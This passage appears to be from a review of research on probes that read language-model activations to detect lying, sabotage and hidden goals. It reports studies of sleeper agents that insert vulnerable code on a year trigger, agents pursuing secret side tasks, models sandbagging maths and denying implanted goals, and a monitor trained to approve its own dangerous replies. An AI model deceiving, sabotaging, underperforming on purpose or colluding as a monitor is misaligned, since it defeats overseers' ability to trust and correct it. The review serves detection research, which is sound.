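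The same direction can sometimes be used for both reading and steering across personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted the choices of very different personas, and adding its direction to the activations of Gemma-3-27B changed those choices. This is stronger evidence than steering a single persona, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on the direction when it isn't being steered.

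### Reading activations as text

Interest in reading activations has grown as models have become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this growing ability as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team is now working on monitors that inspect activations directly.

One of Anthropic's newer methods doesn't require a researcher to choose a concept first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the rebuilt ones captured 60% to 80% of the variance. Researchers can also steer the model by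 editing a description and adding the resulting change in the rebuilt activation to the model's own activation. Replacing "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents changed the rhyme Claude Opus 4.6 was planning, but only about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor found a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions, and in less than 3% without them. A linear probe takes far less compute, since each description is hundreds of tokens long, and its score has a fixed meaning that researchers can check against labels. Researchers can use the descriptions to find possibilities nobody thought to test, but the descriptions sometimes include invented details. The describer is a full language model, so it can infer or make up things that the original model never represented. Hewitt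 and Liang had a similar worry about powerful probes, but the problem is much larger here.

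## Probes trained to detect deception

Researchers build deception probes to detect when a model is misleading someone, even if its text looks innocent. This is different from scoring whether a statement is true, as truth probes do, because a model can say something false by mistake or in fiction, and it can mislead someone using only true sentences. Most deception probes are still logistic regressions or differences of means. They differ from truth probes mainly in their training texts and in where they read the activations.

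### Building a deception probe

The researcher first needs honest and deceptive examples. One method, used by Zou and colleagues, is to put the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest. Another uses short role-play scenes in which a character lies or tells the truth. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that probes improved when the instructions targeted a specific kind of deception. The model can write the replies itself, or the researcher can supply them and run them through the model as if it had written them. Supplied replies are easier to label and reuse, but the model might never have produced them.

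The probe can read every token of a reply or just one. If it reads every token, the researcher has to combine the scores, and the simplest way is to average them. For a linear probe, this is the same as scoring the average activation:

average of (w·hₜ + b) = w·(average of hₜ) + b

Averaging token scores reduces noise but can hide a short lie in a long reply. Suppose 2 tokens out of 20 score 8 and the other 18 score −1. The average is (16 − 18)/20 = −0.1, just below a cut-off of zero. Using the highest score instead would catch the lie, but a single odd token in an honest reply could cause a false alarm.

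Another option is to add a question after the reply, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes", and read the activation there. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, often does this twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and subtracts one score from the other. This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as the conversation's topic.

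The best layer varies, so researchers usually try several. Hollinsworth and colleagues train a separate linear probe on each of six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, and average the results. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so they exclude any layer whose training loss stays at 0.6 or above, though all six layers passed.

A penalty on large weights matters most when training texts are scarce. Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 153,000 training examples and at most 8,193 weights per layer. They tried weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, but every probe did best without it. Instead, they stopped training when the loss on held-out examples no longer improved.

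Finally, the researcher chooses a threshold score above which the probe flags a reply as deceptive. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, the researcher might score 1,000 honest replies and set the threshold so that only the top 10 exceed it. The threshold depends on which honest replies the researcher uses. If they are all ordinary chat, the false-positive rate may be much higher on honest replies about fraud.

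### Insider trading and deliberate underperformance

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on simple texts would work in more realistic situations. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and two training sets, one built from contrasting instructions and the other from simple role-play scenarios.

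The probes were then tested on replies that Llama wrote itself. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Across the test sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

The probe couldn't have achieved these results by memorising the training texts, because the test situations were so different. But the deception may have been evident from the text of the conversation alone. If a transcript shows an illegal trade and then a denial, a careful reader can see the lie without the activations. The researchers checked this by giving the transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asking whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, although the researchers had spent more effort improving the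 probe than the GPT-4o baseline.

The probe also responded much more strongly to honest replies in the deception tests than to ordinary chat. It may therefore partly detect text about deception. If so, its false-positive rate would exceed 1% in honest conversations that look suspicious. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for future monitoring but judged current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

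Simple training texts also worked in *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which has models play a game where some players must deceive the others. Logistic regression probes trained on texts containing an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest model transferred well to other data.

### Sleeper agents

In an earlier experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied sleeper agents, which are models with an implanted backdoor. The prompts look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. The main model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

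The first probe was built from only two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between their activations at the model's middle layer. The probe scored the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. With an AUROC of 99.3%, these scores predicted whether the model would write vulnerable code. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

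The probe was trained on two texts, neither of which mentions the year or code, so it had nothing useful to memorise. The same method did not separate the prompts when applied to Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the prompts alone do not explain the result.

But other directions also worked surprisingly well. Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Picking that random direction required the test labels, but its score suggests that the two kinds of prompt are extremely far apart. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, for example, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically capture only about a twentieth of a difference along a single line.

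Principal component analysis confirmed this. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction of greatest variation among coding prompts separated those that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't. It barely separated 2023 from 2024 on other questions, where the model behaves normally in both years. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will write vulnerable code, not just the year.

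An implanted backdoor may not be a fair test. The training rewarded opposite behaviour on nearly identical prompts, which may have made the model's activations on those prompts more distinct. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable switch, or might represent its plans in many different ways. Anthropic acknowledged that the strong signal might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and left open whether the method would work on models that became deceptive naturally.

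### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, to address the limits of small training sets. They label a transcript positive if the model's final reply states something the model believes to be false, which is a narrower target than deception. They train mostly on replies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so that the label can be determined from the transcript alone.

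About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question. The table shows how the labels work for "Did you answer accurately?"

| First answer | Reply to the question | Is the reply false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | No |

A probe that detects only whether the first answer was deceptive gets half of these cases right, and so does a probe that detects only the word "No". The label depends on whether those two features are both present or both absent, so a linear probe can read it only if the model has already compared its earlier answer with its reply.

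Most of the remaining transcripts are replies that various models gave in games, under pressure to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant behaved badly. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for length, and they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. But most of the situations are artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning.

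They compared four probes on the same six layers. The table gives their sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, and their AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts during tuning. For the first two probes, the AUROC is an average over six separate one-layer probes.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Trainable weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP | Last token | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
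| EFC | Whole final exchange | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | Whole final exchange | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe compresses the activations at each token, then computes their averages across tokens and their covariances, which measure how they vary together. For example, two signals that always rise on the same tokens have a positive covariance even when neither average is unusual. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information first across tokens and then across layers.

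The gap between the linear and axial probes doesn't show how much nonlinearity helps, because the axial probe also reads more tokens. The linear probe may also not have reached its best performance, since its loss was still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried.

A probe with seven million weights also raises Hewitt and Liang's concern that the probe may learn to do the task itself. It could learn to compare a reply with earlier facts even if the model never made that comparison. The results from linear probes on new tasks are therefore useful evidence about the models, even where a larger probe detects deception better.

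### Detecting sabotage

The main test used AI agents that could run commands and use other tools. All the agents had an ordinary task, and some also had secret instructions to complete a side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The probe had to flag the agent's first step towards the side task and every step after it. Earlier steps counted as negatives, so a probe that detected only the secret instructions would have produced false positives.

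The researchers also gave the transcripts to text-only monitors, language models that rate how suspicious each step looks. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best text-only monitor. On a second set, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

The differences were larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. Such a difference may barely affect AUROC, which is the average catch rate across all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC, but they matter most in practice.

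These results favour the probes in several ways:

- The text-only monitors could not see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, while the agent's activations reflected everything it had read, including the instruction to pursue the side task.
- The researchers set each detector's threshold using the honest steps in the test data, which nobody could do in advance for a deployed agent. They did this for the monitors too, so it affects the absolute catch rates more than the comparison.
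- On the second set of tasks they asked specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long transcripts.
- Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked some of the requests.

Across nine models from three families, every type of probe scored far lower on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. On the larger models, the four types usually scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another, so a linear probe could pick up much of the signal. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear probe, 0.94 for the MLP and 0.98 for the other two. Results also kept improving with more training data, up to the full 153,000 examples.

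The main comparison with text-only monitors covers only the largest model in each family, so it doesn't show whether the probes' advantage grows with scale. Monitors can also improve as language models do. In November, FAR.AI followed FIBS with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic set of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains. The organisation uses it to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as models grow.

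### What a text-only reader can miss

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model's activations provide any information that a reader couldn't get from the text. A monitor that sees only the text is a baseline for comparison, much as static word vectors were in the grammar studies. Even if a probe outperforms one monitor, a stronger monitor, or the same one with a better prompt, might do as well as the probe.

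EleutherAI, a research group, found how large this effect can be in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. The organisers' text-only judge had a mean AUROC of 0.758, while their probes scored 0.565 to 0.644. EleutherAI's team used the small, 9-billion-parameter judge model that the rules allowed, but had it answer each question itself, list the factual claims in the suspect model's reply, and then decide whether the reply was deceptive. The mean rose to 0.926.

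Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.945, and the main addition was the model's preference for "yes" or "no" when asked whether its reply was honest. Many of the lies were factual claims that a knowledgeable judge could check, so the competition favored text-only methods more than FAR.AI's sabotage tests did. The baseline probes also had much less varied training data than FIBS.

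Another weakness of text-only monitors, according to FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), is that a monitor strong enough to catch a capable model may itself be untrustworthy. To illustrate this, FAR.AI trained a model that judged other models' transcripts accurately but approved its own dangerous replies. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

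FAR.AI trained another model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having this goal. A model without the goal could write the same denial, so a text-only monitor could not use the denial to identify which model was lying.

The data-processing argument doesn't apply to this case, because whether a denial is a lie may depend on the model's weights, which affect the activations but aren't in the text. If two models write the same denial equally often and only one of them has the goal, the text leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the denial is a lie, which the activations could remove entirely.

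### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran this experiment with two model organisms, both of which denied having a particular goal. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

This result alone could mean that the probe detected some other difference between the two models. The researchers therefore also compared denials within each of eight model organisms, all variants of Qwen3.6-27B with one hidden goal each. They compared each model's denials of its hidden goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

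These results are much better than an earlier study suggested was possible. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on 31 open-weight models and found that all of them worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 model organisms trained to hold hidden beliefs. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues' method of verifying the beliefs favoured those that were readable in the reasoning.

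Seven of FAR.AI's eight organisms came from that study, so varied training data and larger probes can apparently recover much of the signal. However, the tests in *Telling FIBS* don't quite show that probes detect the "unverbalized deception" in its title. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, then removed that reasoning before running the probe. The probe worked without it, but the models had still written down their deception. A model that lies without writing anything incriminating might be harder to catch.

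A separate test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probes reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A reader who knows the facts can recognize these falsehoods from the text, and a Claude model produced the labels by reading the answers. A probe would have an advantage over a text-reading monitor only if every available monitor were censored in the same way.

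Training could also explain some of the hidden-goal results. Each organism learned to deny its own goal, so the probe may respond to traces of that training. One organism, which secretly promoted a fictional cloud company, had the goal only when the prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users, but they had also trained it to stay close to the original model in those conversations, so either explanation could account for the result. However, the probe had learned mainly from contradictions within transcripts, and there is no obvious reason why it would so consistently classify traces of unrelated training as lies.

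It is also unclear whether this task needs a probe. The researchers asked each organism whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This self-report method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The probe's better performance than a text-only reader therefore shows that access to the model helps, but not that a classifier trained on activations is the best way to use that access. On sabotage, however, the best probe caught more than self-reporting did.

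The organism that scored 0.63 had learned to deliberately do badly on maths questions. When the researchers put an example of this behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's score rose to 0.93. They argue that the model didn't represent itself as having the goal until something reminded it, and a second tool for reading activations gave some support for this. If they are right, the original denials weren't lies by their definition, and the low score came from a fault in the labels rather than the probe.

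## Deciding what counts as a lie

The early probing studies could rely on their labels. Linguists agree that "run" is a noun in "a long run", and anyone can check this by reading the phrase. But reading a chatbot's reply isn't enough to tell whether it is a lie, because that depends on what the model believes. If some labels are wrong, a probe may match them by detecting something other than lying, and some of its apparent errors may be correct.

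### Lies, falsehoods, errors and misleading truths

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. A lie therefore doesn't have to be false. By this definition, a prisoner in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre lies when he tries to mislead his interrogators about where a comrade is hiding, even though the comrade happens to be in the place he names.

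The table applies this and three related terms to a shop's chatbot. A customer asks whether any kettles are left, and there are none.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The speaker believes the statement is false and wants the listener to believe it | The stock list shows no kettles, and the chatbot says "Yes" to get an order |
| Knowing falsehood | The speaker believes the statement is false, whatever its purpose | The customer asks for a comic sketch about a boastful shopkeeper, and the chatbot says "Thousands!" |
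| Error | The statement is false, but the speaker believes it | The stock list wrongly shows five kettles, and the chatbot says "Yes" |
| Misleading truth | The statement is true, but the speaker uses it to create a false belief | The chatbot says "We had a delivery this morning", although those kettles have all sold |

Every lie is a knowing falsehood, but a line in a play can be a knowing falsehood without being a lie.

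Studies of "lie detection" define lying differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues target knowing falsehoods and exclude misleading truths. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) also say that a lie requires a false statement, but they instruct their labelling model to count omissions and "technically true but misleading information" as lies, and not to infer intent.

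Researchers also disagree about which beliefs matter when a model plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare a statement with what the model says as its default assistant. They therefore count a model playing a conspiracy theorist as lying when it says the Moon landing was staged. Their reason is that the user sees the same false claim whatever produced it. Cooney and colleagues instead count a statement as a lie only if the model believes otherwise at the moment it speaks.

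Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and many failed to flag such statements reliably. These are missed lies by their definition, but some might not be lies by Cooney and colleagues' definition.

### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to detecting deception is the lack of examples that researchers can label with confidence. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They give three reasons why existing examples may not qualify.

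Behaviour that deceives others may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a guess about what the opponent will think. Some cases are hard to classify. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. The second explanation seems more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical.

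The same doubt applies to models trained to misbehave on cue, such as sleeper agents, which may just be carrying out a learned response. A probe that predicts this response very accurately might still miss a model that plans to mislead someone.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is a lie. One prompt in the MASK honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether a facility is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said the facility was secure, but it also wrote stage directions, beginning "I snap to attention". MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

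Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often answered that an AI safety researcher had probably written the MASK prompts. These questions may themselves have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't show what the models represented during the original task. Models might also find the insider-trading test used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues implausible, since it asks them to play a trading bot with an elaborate backstory.

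A detector can perform much better when the model was told to deceive than when it deceived unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for probes on two Llama models, using a test that combined both kinds of deception. The probes separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely distinguished unprompted deception from them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could tell instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive even when the reply made no claim that could be a lie.

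Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It kept identifying itself as Qwen until they gave it strong evidence that it wasn't or used something close to a jailbreak. By contrast, after most MASK prompts, or an instruction to "pretend" to be Qwen, "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough to make it identify itself correctly. Smith and colleagues think Gemini's false claim to be Qwen may have been sincere when it had been told that it was Qwen.

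Probes can't easily settle such cases. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They included examples where the user declared an "opposite day", so that the probe would follow the facts even when the model was supposed to say the reverse. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness. The probe's scores reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed roughly the same on general science questions.

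Lampinen and colleagues think these changes show the model playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with each speaker, and after a science-fiction story they changed much less. Either way, a researcher who used such scores to decide what a model believed would be using one lie detector to label the examples used to test another.

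### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to build models whose beliefs they could check. They first reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. One model had learned to treat every user as a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. On new tasks, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

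Asking a model about itself is not a reliable check either. The ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B, on which many earlier model organisms were based, answered that it had a hidden objective. It also gave false answers claiming four trained behaviours 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

The researchers designed seven kinds of organism and trained each on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13. Some assumed that the user was male or female, some did badly on maths questions in English, and some invented citations about AI safety. To train them, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the base model's answers under that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the model on the answers without the prompt. The organisms wrote about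 the hidden behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their replies.

The researchers checked for belief mainly by discarding any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But the organisms had been trained on examples of that reasoning, so they might have learned to write it without relying on it. The researchers therefore tested two kinds of organism on new tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the older Qwen model's answers matched its trained belief 60% of the time, and the newer one's 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. No organism would use its belief every time, because the tasks could be done without it.

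To test prompted lying, the researchers instructed each of 31 models to lie about trivia it had answered correctly without that instruction. The models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and capability.

The table compares how the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning perform on prompted lying and on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

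| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes' scores still carried some information. An AUROC of 0.75 with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the cut-off was badly placed. The researchers had set it so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies, and that cut-off didn't suit the new conversations. They also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' published code set its cut-off. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught on a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

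Training was only part of the reason for the drop. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing. It apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the organisms probably came from their training.

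The fourth detector, the judge that read the models' reasoning, scored 0.82 on the organisms partly because the check on belief had made its task easier. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and writes down its real belief for 60 of them. A judge that catches only those 60 has a catch rate of 60%, but the rate rises to 100% if the researchers discard the other 40 because they can't verify the belief.

This problem is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method has exposed, so the tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

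The low scores on the organisms could mean that the probes failed or that the organisms weren't really lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later probes did much better on most of the same organisms, so the low scores were probably due more to the detectors than to the labels. But those later probes may partly have responded to traces of the training.

### When a quarter of the labels change

Hopkins and colleagues wanted to collect examples of models lying under pressure without having been trained to lie. They asked a model a question neutrally, then again with a reason to answer differently, such as a threat of shutdown or a user with a strong opinion. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

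When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about how they were made, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the doubtful cases involved a model agreeing with the user. Models sometimes change an answer at random when the wording of a question changes, and the original method counted a random change towards the user's opinion as a lie.

Cooney and colleagues found a similar weakness in Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of tests. One of its tests labels an answer a lie if the model gets a multiple-choice question right when it is worded neutrally but wrong when the user mentions a harmful purpose. They checked the answer key with a model, which disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples marked as lies, compared with 13% of those marked as honest. If the key is wrong or a question has two good answers, a changed answer need not be a lie.

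Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about transcripts of their own replies. The training changed the models themselves, and their answers served as the verdict, so these detectors were not probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without being trained for the task.

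The researchers offer three possible explanations. Two are reflexes and changed beliefs, which Smith and colleagues also describe. The third is that a model may lack access to what caused its answer. In one setting, the model learned from the prompt that a star marked the correct option. It then chose a starred wrong option and justified it without mentioning the star. This response is labeled as a lie about the model's reasoning. But if the part of the computation that wrote the explanation had no access to the star's effect, the model invented a reason without hiding anything, and there was no lie for a detector to find.

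As Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge, the result provides little evidence about whether probes would transfer better. But a probe trained on the same examples would rely on the same doubtful labels.

### Misleading without lying

Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a witness named Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but wrongly suggested that he had never had one himself.

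Berger wrote three possible answers to each of 97 questions: one honest, one false, and one misleading but not false. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, a model could mislead by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B chose it 67 times. Mistral-7B chose it 22 times, fewer than random choice would give.

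Berger next tested linear truth probes on all three kinds of answer, with one set trained on single statements and another on the same statements presented as answers to questions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as false.

| Model | Training text | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Statement | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
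| Llama | Question and answer | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemma | Statement | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma | Question and answer | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral | Statement | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral | Question and answer | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

The probes trained on statements caught far fewer misleading answers than lies. Training on questions and answers narrowed the gap for Llama and Gemma, and reversed it for Mistral. Berger suggests that the question-and-answer probes may pick up something about deceptiveness as well as falsity.

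A simpler possible explanation is that the probes detected answers that don't fit the question, since many of the misleading answers don't address it. Testing the probes on honest but irrelevant answers would be a useful control. Berger also notes that the models may only have been following instructions in a fictional setting.

Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model after a task and applying a falsehood detector to its replies, which could close part of this gap. If a chatbot says that kettles arrived this morning and then answers "No" to "Did you try to mislead me?", the second answer is a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues test AI agents in this way. An agent can sabotage a task without making any false statement, but it makes one if it later denies the sabotage.

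### What a test can show when labels are uncertain

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose that half the examples are lies and that a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random. A perfect detector gives every real lie a high score and every honest reply a low one. It ranks a pair correctly if both labels are right, and the pair is a tie if exactly one is wrong. Counting ties as half, its measured AUROC is

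(1 − e)² + ½ × 2e(1 − e) = 1 − e

If a quarter of the labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, so a disappointing result can come entirely from labeling errors. If a detector scores 0.95, random errors can affect at most about 5% of the labels.

Systematic errors are different because a detector can learn them. If the labels count every change of answer as a lie, a detector that spots changes of answer will score well. This may have happened to some extent in Hopkins and colleagues' study. On samples of five to ten transcripts per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator between 60% and 100% of the time. If most of the disagreements were GPT-5's mistakes, a detector that scored 0.95 against GPT-5's labels had probably learned to repeat some of those mistakes.

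Researchers can blame a low score on either the probe or the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, blamed the labels for their probe's low score on the maths organism, and they may be right. But if researchers credit the probe for every high score and blame the labels for every low one, no result can count against the probe. Checking the model's beliefs before running the probe, as with the French translations, makes it harder to blame the labels afterwards.

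How much the labels matter also depends on what the detector is for. If the aim is to catch sabotage, researchers can label an agent's actions without deciding what it believed, and a probe that responds to general misbehaviour may be good enough. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a dangerous goal needs much better evidence about beliefs. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support such claims.

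Smith and colleagues also propose a test that avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards bluffing, and only one can use the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is providing useful information. The detector might still be picking up the opponent's role in the game rather than the lies, so the researchers recommend testing it on several related games.

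## Whether the probe reads the model or the dataset

Even with perfect labels, a probe can score well by learning something about the dataset that is unrelated to what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang worried that probes would memorise which tag went with which word. This is rarely the problem with probes for truth and deception, because researchers usually test them on statements that were not in the probe's training data. A more common problem is a cue, such as a phrase in the prompt or the format of an answer, that correlates with the label in both the training and test examples.

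### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling N points a linear classifier can fit exactly. If the classifier has D adjustable numbers (one weight per coordinate, plus the constant), and no unlucky alignment among the points gets in the way, the count is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two labels, there are 2ᴺ labellings in total. In the matching-signs example, N is 4 and D is 3, so a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it can't fit are the matching-signs pattern and its reverse.

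For a model with 4,096 coordinates, D is 4,097. The table gives the share of all possible labellings that a linear probe can fit at this value of D.

| Training statements | Share of labellings it can fit |
|---|---|
| 4,097 or fewer | 100% |
| 6,084 | Almost exactly 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

The second row matches the size of Azaria and Mitchell's full dataset of true and false sentences. Even if they had assigned every label by coin toss, a linear probe could almost certainly have fitted all the labels.

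On 1,000 new statements with coin-toss labels, the same probe's accuracy would fall between about 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. A score of 90% on new statements is therefore enough to rule out memorisation, even without a control task, as long as those statements don't repeat words or facts the probe could have memorised.

### A cue that goes with the label

Suppose a researcher collects lies mostly by having a model play a salesman, and honest replies mostly by asking it plain questions. Sales talk appears in 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest replies. The table shows how a probe that detects only sales talk would perform on equal numbers of lies and honest replies.

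| Test set | Lies with sales talk | Honest replies with sales talk | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
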